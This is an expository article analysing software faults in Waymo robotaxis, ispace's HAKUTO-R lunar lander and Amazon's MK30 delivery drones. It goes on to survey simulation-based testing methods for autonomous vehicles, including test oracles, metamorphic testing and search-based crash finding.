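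| State of the software | Cost assigned to the closed lane | Cost of braking in lane | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the closure and ranks it correctly | 40 | 15 | Brakes |
| Recognizes the closure but ranks it too low | 5 | 15 | Enters the closed lane |
| Does not recognize the closure | 0 | 15 | Enters the closed lane |

Software with both faults behaves as in the last row, and the wrong ranking stays dormant because the planner has no recognized closure to rank. If engineers then improve only the recognition, the car behaves as in the middle row and still enters the closed lane. An improvement in one component would have activated a fault in another, as the August release did with the school buses.

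Waymo does not identify the "other freeway hazards". One passenger, Elliot Slade, told The Washington Times (2026) that his car "started freaking out" near a merge. Merging traffic may plausibly be one of these hazards, but a passenger cannot tell what the software was responding to.

Waymo could separate the two causes by checking in the recorded data whether the planner had received the closure as input. It could also replay each drive with the closure marked by hand. If the car still enters the closed area, the planner's ranking of priorities is wrong.

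The remedy addressed both causes. Waymo's first recall report to NHTSA, on 17 June, described the planned changes only in general terms. The amended report of 2 July lists better recognition of construction zones and a higher priority for them over other freeway hazards. The cars would also slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone, which reduces the danger whichever fault led them there. Waymo also expanded what remote assistance could do in such cases. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

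### Finding conflicts between priorities

The school-bus hotfix prioritizes one aim over another, while the freeway remedy gives more weight to construction zones. With either method, Waymo must still decide what the car should do in each conflict. A rule that a car must never enter a closed lane would be wrong if a police officer were directing traffic into it, and a car waiting for a school bus may have an ambulance behind it.

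Engineers can look for such conflicts before a car encounters them. If the software has 20 driving rules, there are 190 pairs, few enough for people to review each one and decide which rule should take priority. Conflicts among three rules are harder to cover because there are 1,140 groups of three.

Testing each pair of rules requires a situation in which the software determines that both apply. Before August 2025, a loading school bus alone did not expose Waymo's fault, because the software did not yet predict that the bus was trying to leave. A test team would also have had to make the software predict this.

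### New entries and the California ban

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more times on 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes these figures from the documents for a new recall, 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles.

The day after three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone, another tried to overtake police running a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car holds back the traffic behind it. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. It had evidently detected the patrol car, since it tried to pass, but may have treated the patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle.

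California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A department spokesperson called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing repeated entries into zones where people were working. The Machine Record places three of the entries the department described near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide a few days later and filed the recall on 19 November.

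The public accounts of 26E086 do not mention the cause Waymo gave in June or any other cause. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that, in unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving in it. That description fits both a closure the software recognized but gave too low a priority and one it did not recognize. Waymo was still working on a remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

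The June update does not seem to have reduced the rate of entries. Waymo listed 13 for roughly the first six months of public freeway rides, or about 2.2 a month. The 11 new entries came in the four and a half months after freeway driving resumed, or about 2.4 a month. The comparison is crude because Waymo may have driven many more freeway miles in the later period, and the June report mentions other events without counting them.

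All 11 occurred within six weeks. A later software release could have caused the cluster, as the August 2025 release did with the school buses, but so could an increase in roadworks. Without a published cause, the dates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over its cars' behavior at intersections where police or other emergency personnel direct traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The software may have discarded the instruction when the car could no longer detect the officer, much as Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's past positions, but Waymo has not published enough detail to confirm this. Waymo had finished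 updating the fleet on 6 November.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo says its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), and 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers. It also reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries in the November recall.

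Human drivers pass school buses illegally too. On 12 January in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them while the Waymo car was still waiting. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the hotfix had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the risk was low. If the 12 cited events were the only ones, it would still be consistent with a collision risk of up to about 22% per event, at the 95% confidence level. Waymo makes a better argument in its recall report, which states that the cars' ability to detect people and avoid collisions remained fully functional as they passed the buses. A car might therefore have responded to a child stepping out, even while passing the bus. But it would have had to detect the child early enough to stop,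 and a bus can hide a child crossing in front of it until the last moment.

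## The HAKUTO-R lunar lander: a correct altitude reading rejected

ispace, a Tokyo company that builds lunar landers, explained the loss of its first one in more detail than Waymo's recall reports give. The HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander crashed on 26 April 2023 (Japanese time) after its software rejected altitude readings that were correct. A month later, ispace (2023) published its analysis of the flight data.

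The descent began about 100 km above the Moon. The lander's computer tracked altitude by calculating changes in speed and position from the acceleration sensed by an inertial measurement unit, while a laser rangefinder measured the distance to the ground. According to SpaceNews, the two altitudes agreed until the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where it was due to land. Beyond the rim the ground dropped by about 3 km, so the measured altitude rose by the same amount. The software classified this rise as a sensor fault and blocked the rangefinder's data from then on.

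The lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 m/s in an upright position. By its own estimate it had reached the surface, but it was still about 5 km up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of propellant, and then fell. Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, gave the impact speed as more than 100 m/s. That fits a fall from 5 km under lunar gravity, which would end at √(2 × 1.62 × 5,000) ≈ 127 m/s. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that radio amateurs who had monitored the lander's signal also concluded that it had been in free fall.

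The lander could not have reached the ground under power. At 1 m/s, the last 5 km would have taken 83 minutes, and the engines would have had to cancel 1.62 m/s of falling speed every second, for a total of about 8,100 m/s. That is roughly five times the lander's earlier orbital speed.

If the two altitudes agreed before the lander reached the crater rim, the drop there explains only 3 km of the 5 km error. The other 2 km may have come from drift in the inertial estimate once it had no readings to correct it, or from ground that continued to drop, but ispace's analysis gives no breakdown.

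ispace attributes the wrong estimate to software that "did not perform as expected". The filter itself did what its designers intended, though. Ujiie called it a deliberate choice to make the control system "more robust against a sensor hardware failure". In the terms of ISO 21448, this was a functional insufficiency and not a malfunction.

### How a plausibility check works

The lander's filter was a plausibility check, which rejects a measurement when

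|measured − predicted| > limit.

The prediction is the last estimate, updated for the vehicle's motion. A lander's inertial unit measures the lander's motion but not changes in the height of the ground, so without a terrain map, the software implicitly assumes that the ground ahead is level when it predicts the next reading.

In this invented example, the software expects a reading of 8 km, the rangefinder returns 11 km, and the limit is 0.5 km.

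| Reason for the gap | True height above ground | Predicted | Measured | If the software rejects the reading | If the software accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ground has dropped by 3 km | 11 km | 8 km | 11 km | Tries to land 3 km too high | Lands normally |
| The rangefinder adds 3 km by mistake | 8 km | 8 km | 11 km | May land, if the estimate stays accurate | Hits the ground at speed |

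The software has the same two numbers in both rows, so no limit can separate the two cases. A limit above 3 km would accept the correct reading over the crater, but it would also accept the wrong reading from the broken sensor.

Whether a large altitude discrepancy is more likely to come from a broken sensor or from the terrain depends on the route. ispace's engineers assumed that it probably meant a malfunctioning sensor, according to Quartz. Suppose a faulty rangefinder produces a 3 km discrepancy on 1 landing in 100, and the approach to a site on a plain crosses an unexpected 3 km drop on 1 landing in 10,000. On that approach, a 3 km discrepancy means a broken sensor about 99% of the time. On a route over the rim of Atlas, the drop is certain, so the same discrepancy means a broken sensor only about 1% of the time, and the engineers' assumption is almost always wrong.

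### When the software never accepts the sensor again

A single rejected reading does little harm. The lander crashed because the rejection lasted.

This can happen in two ways: the software may mark the sensor as failed and stop using it, or it may keep checking every new reading against the same limit. Mehta presumes that the lander's software had marked the rangefinder as failed, but the second design would have had the same result. If the lander in the example descends at 50 m/s, then after one minute the software estimates 5 km and the rangefinder measures 8 km, and after two minutes they give 2 km and 5 km. Each prediction starts from the previous wrong estimate, so the gap remains 3 km all the way down.

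Permanently rejecting a sensor's readings is a doubtful policy even when the sensor has failed. The computer calculates position by integrating acceleration twice, so small errors grow quickly. An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.001 m/s² becomes an altitude error of ½ × 0.001 × 600² = 180 m after ten minutes. A lander that loses its only altimeter early in the descent will probably crash whichever reading it uses.

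A re-acceptance rule lets the software use a sensor again after rejecting its readings. One version widens the limit as the estimate becomes less certain. A Kalman filter, the standard method for combining a prediction with measurements, can do this automatically if its limit scales with its own uncertainty. If the limit in the example starts at 0.5 km and grows by 25 m for every second without an accepted reading, it reaches 3 km after 100 seconds. At that point the software estimates an altitude of 3 km, accepts a reading of 6 km and still has time to correct the descent.

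This rule would also wrongly readmit a rangefinder with a constant 3 km error. A stricter version would first check whether the rejected readings change as the lander's motion implies. Past the rim, they fall by 50 m every second, matching the lander's speed, whereas a frozen sensor repeats one value and a noisy one fluctuates. A constant offset also passes this test, so the software needs other information to detect it, such as a second altimeter or a map that shows the crater. With a map, the software could predict the 3 km drop at the rim and would only have to allow for it coming slightly early or late.

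### A change of landing site

ispace originally planned to land at Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. Mehta writes that ispace selected that site two months before the critical design review, the formal examination of a finished design, which it completed in February 2021. ispace later moved the landing to Atlas, in Ujiie's words "to maximize the benefit of the mission" for the company and its payload customers. Mehta says the company chose the final site only a month before the December 2022 launch, while Quartz, reporting on the same briefing, says months before.

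ispace had carried out many landing simulations, but it concluded that they did not adequately include the lunar environment along the lander's route. MarketBeat's *Crash of private Japanese moon lander blamed on software, last-minute location switch* reports a blunter version from Ujiie, that the advance simulations left out the terrain of the new site.

The approach route matters as much as the landing site. A crater floor can be nearly as flat as a plain, so a simulation of only the last few hundred metres at Atlas could have shown no problem. The fault appeared only when the lander crossed a large step in the ground earlier in the approach. Simulated approaches over Lacus Somniorum would not have triggered it, however many the engineers ran, just as Monte Carlo trials of a Mars rover cannot reveal a hazard missing from the simulated terrain.

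An engineer could have found the problem without simulating a landing, by comparing the largest step in the elevation profile along the new route with the filter's limit. But the engineer would have had to know that the comparison was necessary. Draper, an American engineering company, had developed the software, and ispace accepted the blame because the fault came from the requirements it had given Draper. If those requirements had included the largest terrain step the filter could tolerate, the change of site would have violated a written requirement. It is not publicly known whether they included this limit.

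Repeating the work for a new site can be expensive. Mehta reports that NASA moved the landing site for the first lander built by Intuitive Machines, an American company, from near the equator to near the south pole. The modifications that followed raised the contract's value from $77 million to $116.3 million.

### Drones that shut down their motors in the air

In two crashes of Amazon delivery drones on 16 December 2024, the software made the opposite error by accepting false readings. The drones, six-propeller MK30s that take off and land vertically, were returning to their landing pad at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. One cut power to its propellers 66 m above the ground, a height from which a fall takes less than four seconds. Four minutes later, another did the same at 56 m.

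The NTSB's record of one crash, reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), which carries a Bloomberg report, adds from NTSB documents that faulty readings from the lidar, which the drone used to estimate its altitude, caused the software to wrongly register a landing. According to Bloomberg, the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain, and the drones were flying in light rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The evidence that the update caused the crash is therefore much stronger than the evidence that rain contributed.

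The previous model, the MK27, also had two squat switches, which Amazon removed from the MK30. These are metal prongs under the body that push in when the drone touches the ground. One of Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the software confirmed a landing when two of the three sensors agreed. At 66 m neither prong would have been pushed in, so the lidar reading alone would not have confirmed a landing.

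If each sensor falsely indicated a landing on 1 flight in 1,000, independently of the others, a drone that relied on one sensor would shut down in the air once in 1,000 flights. With a two-of-three vote, it would do so on about 3 flights in a million. The real improvement would be smaller because the two switches are alike, and mud or a bent frame could jam both.

Amazon called Bloomberg's reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that the old sensors would have prevented the crashes. The NTSB's probable cause finding does not mention the switches. At most, their absence explains why nothing caught the false reading, and that explanation relies on unnamed sources.

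A plausibility check like the lander's might also have caught the false reading. A drone at 66 m cannot reach the ground in a tenth of a second, so the check would have rejected a sudden drop to zero. It would have accepted a gradual decline, and the NTSB did not specify in its stated cause which occurred.

The software could also have required more evidence before acting. Running the motors for another two seconds on the ground to confirm a landing wastes a little battery, but cutting them in the air destroys the drone, so a single doubtful signal should not be enough to stop the motors.

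### Comparing the remedies

A second sensor of a different kind would have helped in both cases. Over the crater, its reading would have matched the rangefinder's and shown that the prediction was wrong. Over Pendleton, it would have contradicted the lidar. A re-acceptance rule would have helped only the lander. On the drones, it could have made matters worse by eventually accepting a persistent false reading.

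Amazon says it has found ways to replicate the removed sensors and now uses several inputs so that one wrong lidar reading cannot cause an accident, but it has not explained how. Software that infers contact with the ground from indirect signs can also be wrong. *VOXL2 detected landing at ~27m altitude and cut motors* (restore, 2024), a post on the manufacturer's forum, reports such an error in a much smaller drone. A reply explained that the drone was so lightly loaded that it hovered at less than 20% throttle. The low throttle, combined with strong vibration during the descent, triggered a false landing detection. Both signals were misleading, but a switch on the landing gear would have stayed open.

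ispace's next lander, Resilience, showed how little software can do when the altimeter itself fails. ispace (2025) found that valid rangefinder readings arrived too late for the lander to brake, and traced this to the rangefinder hardware and not the guidance software. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* gives the last telemetry as 193 m above the surface at 42 m/s, less than five seconds from impact. This was a real sensor failure, the kind of event the first lander's filter was meant to survive, and ispace's account mentions no second altimeter that could have taken over.

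Company officials said the software fixes made after the first mission had worked, according to *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025). The flight may not have tested them thoroughly. Ujiie had said beforehand that the company had also "carefully selected how to approach the landing site" (Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon*). If the new route avoided high crater rims, the revised filter was never tested on a step like the one at Atlas. For its third and fourth missions, ispace is choosing its landing sensors again and expanding its tests, at an extra cost of up to 1.5 billion yen.

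Repeating tests after a change worked better for Amazon, at least in part. The drones crashed while the company was testing the software update on a closed range, and nobody was hurt. But those tests did not reveal that desert dust could interfere with the altitude sensors. Amazon found this after the MK30 began flying in a new location, near Phoenix, and it paused deliveries in January 2025. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration approved a test plan in March to validate the changes, including updates to altitude sensing.

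Amazon made more than 5,000 test flights, according to FLYING. Even if none of them had a false landing, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,700 flights, at 95% confidence. Regular service has since provided stronger evidence, because by August 2026 Amazon was making thousands of deliveries a day, and a fault that frequent would have shown up daily. The later crashes that DroneXL (2026) lists were collisions with a crane, a cable and a building.

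## Testing navigation software in simulation

Amazon lost a drone in each crash on its test range. Because simulated crashes cost nothing, engineers can test navigation software in many more situations than a test range allows. Deciding whether the vehicle did the right thing in each simulated drive is harder than running the drives, and people cannot watch a million drives to check.

A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a program has passed a test. For a program that sorts numbers, it is easy to check that the output is in order. Driving is harder to judge because there is no list of correct steering angles, and in many situations several different manoeuvres would be fine. This difficulty is known as the oracle problem, and *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) still describes it as unresolved.

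### What counts as a failure

The simplest oracle flags any collision. This check is reliable and takes little computation because the simulator tracks the exact position of every object, but it does not detect near misses, such as a car passing 10 cm from a child. It also does not show who was at fault. *AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts a crash against the car only if the car failed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle in front or failed to yield to a vehicle with right of way.

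Distance and timing checks catch near misses. In *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), the car fails if it is still moving within 1 m of a crossing pedestrian. When another vehicle cuts in, the car fails if the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) drops below 0.5 seconds. Someone has to choose these limits, and a car that drives by a pedestrian at a distance of 1.1 m would pass the first test at any speed.

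Other oracles check whether cars obey traffic rules. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) compares each car's recorded movement with the traffic lights, stop signs and speed limits along its route. Such checks can be quite accurate for the rules they cover. In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026), which uses a language model to help write the test scenes, the automatic count of violations matched human assessors' count in most cases.

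None of these oracles considers what the software had perceived. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, give each stage of the driving system its own check:

- **Perception:** how well the boxes that the software draws around objects match the true ones, with more weight on nearby objects.
- **Prediction:** how far each predicted path lies from the object's real path. The researchers first shift the real path by any position error that perception had already made, so that prediction does not get the blame for it.
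- **Planning:** how often the planned path overlaps the predicted position of an object that the software had itself detected.
- **Control:** how far the car's actual position and speed differ from the plan.

The planning check is meant to catch cases where a vehicle senses a hazard and drives into it anyway. It flags any path that overlaps a detected object, whatever score the software gave that object. It would therefore have flagged the Waymo car's path through the utility pole, even though the pole's low damage score gave that path a low penalty. The disadvantage is false alarms, such as when a car drives over a plastic bag.

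The table applies these oracles to simulated versions of earlier cases, judging from the published accounts.

| Case | Collision check | Distance and rule checks | Planned path against detected objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car hits the pole | Flags it | Flag it | Flags it before impact |
| Waymo car underrates a pole behind a kerb and drives past | Passes | Pass | Passes |
| Waymo car enters the flood | Passes, unless the simulator treats deep water as an obstacle | Pass, unless someone has written a rule about water | Flags it, if the software lists the water as an object |
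| Waymo car leaves a loading school bus too early | Passes | Flag it, if the rules cover stop arms | Passes |
| Uber car hits Elaine Herzberg | Flags it | Flag it | Flags it only about 1.2 seconds before impact |

In Tempe, the planned path avoided the places where the software predicted Herzberg would be, so the planning check would have passed for most of the approach. The prediction check would have flagged the problem earlier. In the second row, the fault is active but masked, so an oracle that checks only the car's path cannot detect it.

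Learned planners allow a similar diagnosis if they output the objects they detect. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) checks whether the planner had a matching detection within 2 m of the object it hit. If there was a match and the forecast was also right, the planning stage was at fault.

### Bugs that developers have already fixed

Researchers can test how useful simulation is by taking bugs from a project's history and asking whether a simulator could have revealed them. Sotiropoulos and co-authors did this in 2017 for 33 bugs in academic software for outdoor robot navigation. They found that a low-fidelity simulation of the surroundings was enough to reveal many of the bugs, according to *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, a larger study by Timperley, Afzal and colleagues a year later.

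Timperley and colleagues studied ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, planes and ground vehicles that runs on more than a million machines. They identified 228 bug fixes among about 29,000 code changes. Few of the bugs depended on anything difficult to simulate, though the researchers had expected most to be hard to reproduce in simulation.

| What the bug depended on | Bugs out of 228 |
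|---|---|
| Specific physical hardware | 10 |
| Several events at the same time | 13 |
| Surroundings, such as wind or obstacles | 22 |
| A particular configuration of the software | 81 |

Only six of the 228 bugs crashed the program or were likely to. Another 17 affected only logs or status messages, and the remaining 205 changed how the vehicle behaved while the software kept running. Fuzzing, a common testing method, feeds a program random inputs and waits for it to crash, so it would have missed nearly all of these bugs without a better way to detect incorrect behavior.

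One of the bugs was a missing "break" statement, which made the command to release a drone's parachute also start a motor test. Disarming the drone and then releasing the parachute was enough to expose the bug in simulation. The oracle was a written condition for the state the drone should be in afterwards, which the drone violated by arming itself.

These results apply to one project with a fairly simple control loop. Developers may also have reported and fixed the easy bugs more often than the difficult ones. A project's history also contains only the bugs that somebody found, so it leaves out faults that are still latent. For example, a filter that rejects correct readings over a deep crater would not be in the records if no vehicle had flown over one.

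*A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* covers ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used autopilots, and identifies mishandled sensor readings as the leading cause of crashes due to bugs. When the researchers simulated sensor bugs, they found that the projects' records understated how often these bugs caused trouble and how serious it was.

### Comparing two runs

Metamorphic testing does not require the tester to know the correct output for any input. The tester runs the software on an original input and a changed one, then checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. *MetaSpace* (2026), which applies the method to robots and other embodied agents, gives a general form of the test. The software f turns an input x into an output y = f(x), and a transformation φ produces a second input x′ = φ(x), with output y′ = f(x′). The test fails if y and y′ break a stated rule,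 called a metamorphic relation.

In the best-known experiment on a driving system, Zhou and Sun (2019) tested how Baidu's Apollo detects obstacles in lidar data. Apollo uses its map to define a region of interest, the roads and junctions where a car could drive. A filter discards lidar points outside this region, a neural network groups the remaining points into obstacles, and another step draws a box around each one. Zhou and Sun tested the metamorphic relation that adding a few points outside the region must not make an obstacle inside it disappear. For example, an insect 100 m away should not stop Apollo from detecting a pedestrian in front of the car.

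They ran the test as follows:

1. Take 1,000 random frames from lidar data that Baidu had recorded on real roads. A frame usually contained more than 100,000 points.
2. Run the software on each frame and count the obstacles.
3. Scatter 10 extra points at random positions outside the region of interest, and run the software again.
4. Record a violation if the second count is lower than the first.
5. Repeat the experiment with 100 extra points, and then with 1,000.

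The last column of this table, calculated separately, shows what the rates would have been if every added point had the same small chance of hiding an obstacle in any frame.

| Points added | Frames with fewer obstacles | Expected if all points and frames were alike |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% | 24% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% | 94% |

The measured rates rise much more slowly than the calculated ones, so some frames are probably far more fragile than others. A likely example is a frame with a distant pedestrian whom the software only just detects. In one case, adding 10 points was enough to make the software miss a pedestrian.

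Zhou and Sun reported the fault to Baidu on 10 March 2018. The Apollo team confirmed it nine days later and suggested training the neural network on similarly altered data.

Zhou and Sun's test compared the number of obstacles, not their identity, so it passed if one obstacle vanished and a false one appeared. Some violations may also have been harmless, since the software could have merged two boxes into one or dropped an obstacle that had never existed. A violation shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, or that the rule is, but not which. Zhou and Sun also did not test Apollo's tracker, which might have compensated for an obstacle that vanished in a single frame. Their results therefore do not show how often a car would have hit something.

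The fault is also several years old, but *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (Zhang, Towey and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar weakness in Apollo's camera software, which detected obstacles inconsistently when the researchers changed the brightness of parts of the scene.

### A relation for rocks

The same method could test a rover's terrain evaluation. A natural relation is that raising a rock must never lower its cost. The tester takes a height map, makes one rock taller, runs the evaluator again and compares the two costs. Changing the height map is better than changing the camera images, because a taller rock in an image also hides some of the ground behind it.

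Suppose an evaluator gives each rock a hazard score from 0 to 255. The score rises in proportion to the rock's height, reaches its maximum at 20 cm, and is rounded down. One faulty version does not cap the score at 255, so higher values wrap round and start again from zero, as happens when a program stores too large a number in 8 bits. Another faulty version makes every score a tenth of what it should be.

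| Height of rock | Correct score | Score that wraps round | Score ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 127 | 127 | 12 |
| 20 cm | 255 | 255 | 25 |
| 21 cm | 255 | 11 | 26 |

The relation exposes the wrapping fault when a test increases a rock's height from 20 to 21 cm, because the score drops from 255 to 11. It never exposes the version whose scores are ten times too low, because a taller rock still scores higher than a shorter one. Metamorphic testing detects inconsistent scores but misses an evaluator that is consistently wrong.

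Curiosity's evaluator, GESTALT, ignored sharpness, so it would probably have satisfied a rule that sharper rocks must never receive a smaller penalty. A stricter rule, that sharper rocks must receive a larger penalty, would have revealed the problem, but someone would have thought to write it only if they already suspected that sharp rocks were dangerous.

Even correct code can violate a sensible relation. For example, a taller rock on the downhill side of a slope would make the disc that GESTALT fits to the ground slightly more level. If slope was the worst of the three measurements, the ground would then get a slightly better rating.

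Testers allow a tolerance for such exceptions. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) sorts deviations into minor, small, moderate and large, and counts only moderate and large ones as violations. It leaves the thresholds to experts in each application. A tolerance that is too wide will hide real faults.

Relations about driving need the same care. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes several for a car trying to avoid a detected obstacle. According to one, the car should steer the same way if the obstacle changes size. That is reasonable for a small change, but a car may have to swerve further around a lorry than around a bicycle.

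Sometimes a mistake in the set-up reveals a fault. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering tested a simulated drone by rotating its surroundings, which should not have affected its behaviour. They forgot to rotate the sun with the other objects, so in some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad, and the drone had trouble landing. The scenes were no longer equivalent, so the expectation of unchanged behaviour did not strictly apply, but the weakness in the vision system was real.

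### Searching for a crash

Someone must choose a scene before an oracle can evaluate it. Most random scenes are uneventful, so researchers use search algorithms that learn from each run how to make the next one more dangerous.

Adaptive stress testing treats this as a game against the vehicle. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, presents the method and uses it to look for near collisions with a prototype collision avoidance system for aircraft. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. Their version has four parts:

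- **State:** the position and velocity of each pedestrian relative to the car.
- **Disturbance:** what the search may change at each time step, namely each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and velocity.
- **Reward:** a number that tells the search how well it is doing.
- **Search:** an algorithm that repeats the scene many times and learns which disturbances earn the highest reward.

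The reward at each step is

- 0, if the car has hit a pedestrian;
- −10,000 − 1,000 × distance between car and pedestrian, if time has run out without a collision;
- −log(1 + M) at every other step, where M measures how unusual the disturbance is.

M is 0 for a pedestrian who keeps walking at a steady pace and a sensor without errors, and it increases with sudden movements and large errors. For a collision that takes 20 steps, the total score is 20 × −log 2 ≈ −14 if every disturbance is mild (M = 1) and about −28 if every disturbance is unusual (M = 3). A run that ends without a collision scores about −12,000 if the pedestrian is 2 m from the car and about −10,500 if the distance is 0.5 m. The search therefore first learns to bring the pedestrian closer to the car. Once it has found a collision, it looks for a more likely one.

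Koren and colleagues used two search algorithms to look for collisions in simulation, and both found them. The simulated car stopped for the nearest pedestrian in the road but ignored anyone not yet in it, even though it had measured their position and speed. The algorithms produced collisions by moving pedestrians quickly off the kerb. The researchers already knew about this weakness and wanted to see whether the search would find it, so the experiment demonstrated the method but did not uncover a new fault.

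Lee also describes a version that looks for scenes in which one system fails and another does not, which engineers can use to compare a new software release with the previous one. In principle, such a search could have exposed how Waymo's August 2025 release changed its cars' behaviour around school buses, if the simulated buses had been realistic enough.

Li and colleagues applied a genetic algorithm to Apollo. Each candidate is a sequence of manoeuvres by the other vehicles, such as changing lane or slowing down. The algorithm runs a set of candidates and keeps the most dangerous. It then swaps manoeuvres between pairs of them, makes random changes and runs the new set. It measures danger by

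safety potential = distance the car can travel without hitting anything − distance it needs to stop.

At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop. Its safety potential is the free road ahead minus this stopping distance. With 60 m of free road, the safety potential is 10 m, but if another car cuts in 35 m ahead, it drops to −15 m. When the algorithm finds a near miss, it searches similar scenes more thoroughly. If it stops making progress, it restarts with scenes as different as possible from those it has tried.

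AV-Fuzzer found 13 scenes in which Apollo crashed. Random testing found one in the same amount of time, and adaptive stress testing found five. The 13 crashes were of five types. The other methods found at most two types, even with ten times as long to search.

A search of this kind works well when danger increases gradually, because each step towards the fault improves the score. Waymo's pole fault would have been harder to find, because a hard road edge in the map would have masked the low damage score, and the search's own score would not have improved as it got closer. Neither search varied the map. The crosswalk search could change only pedestrians and sensor errors, and AV-Fuzzer could change only the other vehicles.

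### More recent search methods

Searches that select scenarios only for how dangerous they are tend to find the same weaknesses repeatedly. Wang and colleagues ran AV-Fuzzer and a similar tool, BehAVExplor, on an open-source driving system called Pylot. They could not trace 47 of AV-Fuzzer's 98 failures, or 190 of BehAVExplor's 265, to a single stage of the system, usually because several stages had made errors. BehAVExplor found 57 failures that came from prediction alone, but only nine from planning alone.

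MoDitector therefore lets the tester choose a stage to attack. It scores each scene by

error in the chosen stage − average error in the other stages − smallest distance to another object.

MoDitector found an average of 216.7 scenes in which only the chosen stage had gone wrong before a collision, compared with 79.0 for the best of the other tools. Some advantage was likely because the other tools did not target such scenes. MoDitector's definition excludes crashes that need errors in two stages at once.

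Testing each stage separately would not replace this kind of search, because the rest of the system often masks an error. When the researchers corrupted the output of one stage, moderate errors caused the system to fail in at most 17% of runs.

Another recent approach is to spend less time on uneventful scenes. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) uses risk forecasts to focus the search, which helped DriveFuzz, an older tool, expose more failures.

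### Reducing a failing scene to its cause

A search may produce a crash in a scene with dozens of objects, most of which have nothing to do with it. Von Stein and Elbaum, in *Automated Environment Reduction for Debugging Robotic Systems*, adapted a method called delta debugging to remove them:

1. Divide the objects into groups, for example by how close together they are.
2. Remove some of the groups and run the robot again.
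3. If the same failure occurs, keep the smaller scene and continue from there.
4. If it does not, try removing other groups, or divide the objects into smaller ones.
5. Stop when no further removal preserves the failure.

Robots do not behave identically in every run, even in a simulator, so a single run can be misleading. If a failure occurs in half of all runs, one run may miss it, and the algorithm would then wrongly classify an object it had removed as essential. When the failure does not appear, Von Stein and Elbaum repeat the run three more times. Four runs reduce the chance of missing the failure to about 6%, or to about 20% if it occurs in only a third of runs.

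A method that removes objects from simulated scenes was tested on a simulated Husky, a four-wheeled ground robot, in three scenes. In one, which contained 43 objects, the robot could get stuck in a gap 1 m wide and 2 m deep. Across the scenes, the method removed 78% of the objects on average and still reproduced the failure.

This kind of reduction finds the objects a failure requires, but not objects that could have prevented it. A reduced scene of Waymo's crash would contain the pole and the alley, but engineers would have to add objects to learn that another obstacle beside the pole could have prevented the crash.

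The result also describes only the surroundings. To find the faulty component, engineers would still have to examine what each stage of the software produced in the reduced scene, for example with checks like MoDitector's. This is easier in a small scene, which has fewer tracks and predictions to inspect.

### When simulators disagree

A simulator may produce failures that would not occur on the road and miss dangers that would. Simple simulators give the software the true position of every object and simplify the vehicle's motion. Detailed simulators generate camera or lidar data and model the vehicle's physics, but each test takes longer.

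Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenes in both kinds of simulator. The outcome was the same in 78.5% of scenes for a version of Autoware and 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner from the Technical University of Munich. These matches offer limited reassurance because most were scenes that passed in both simulators. Only 1.7% of all scenes failed in both.

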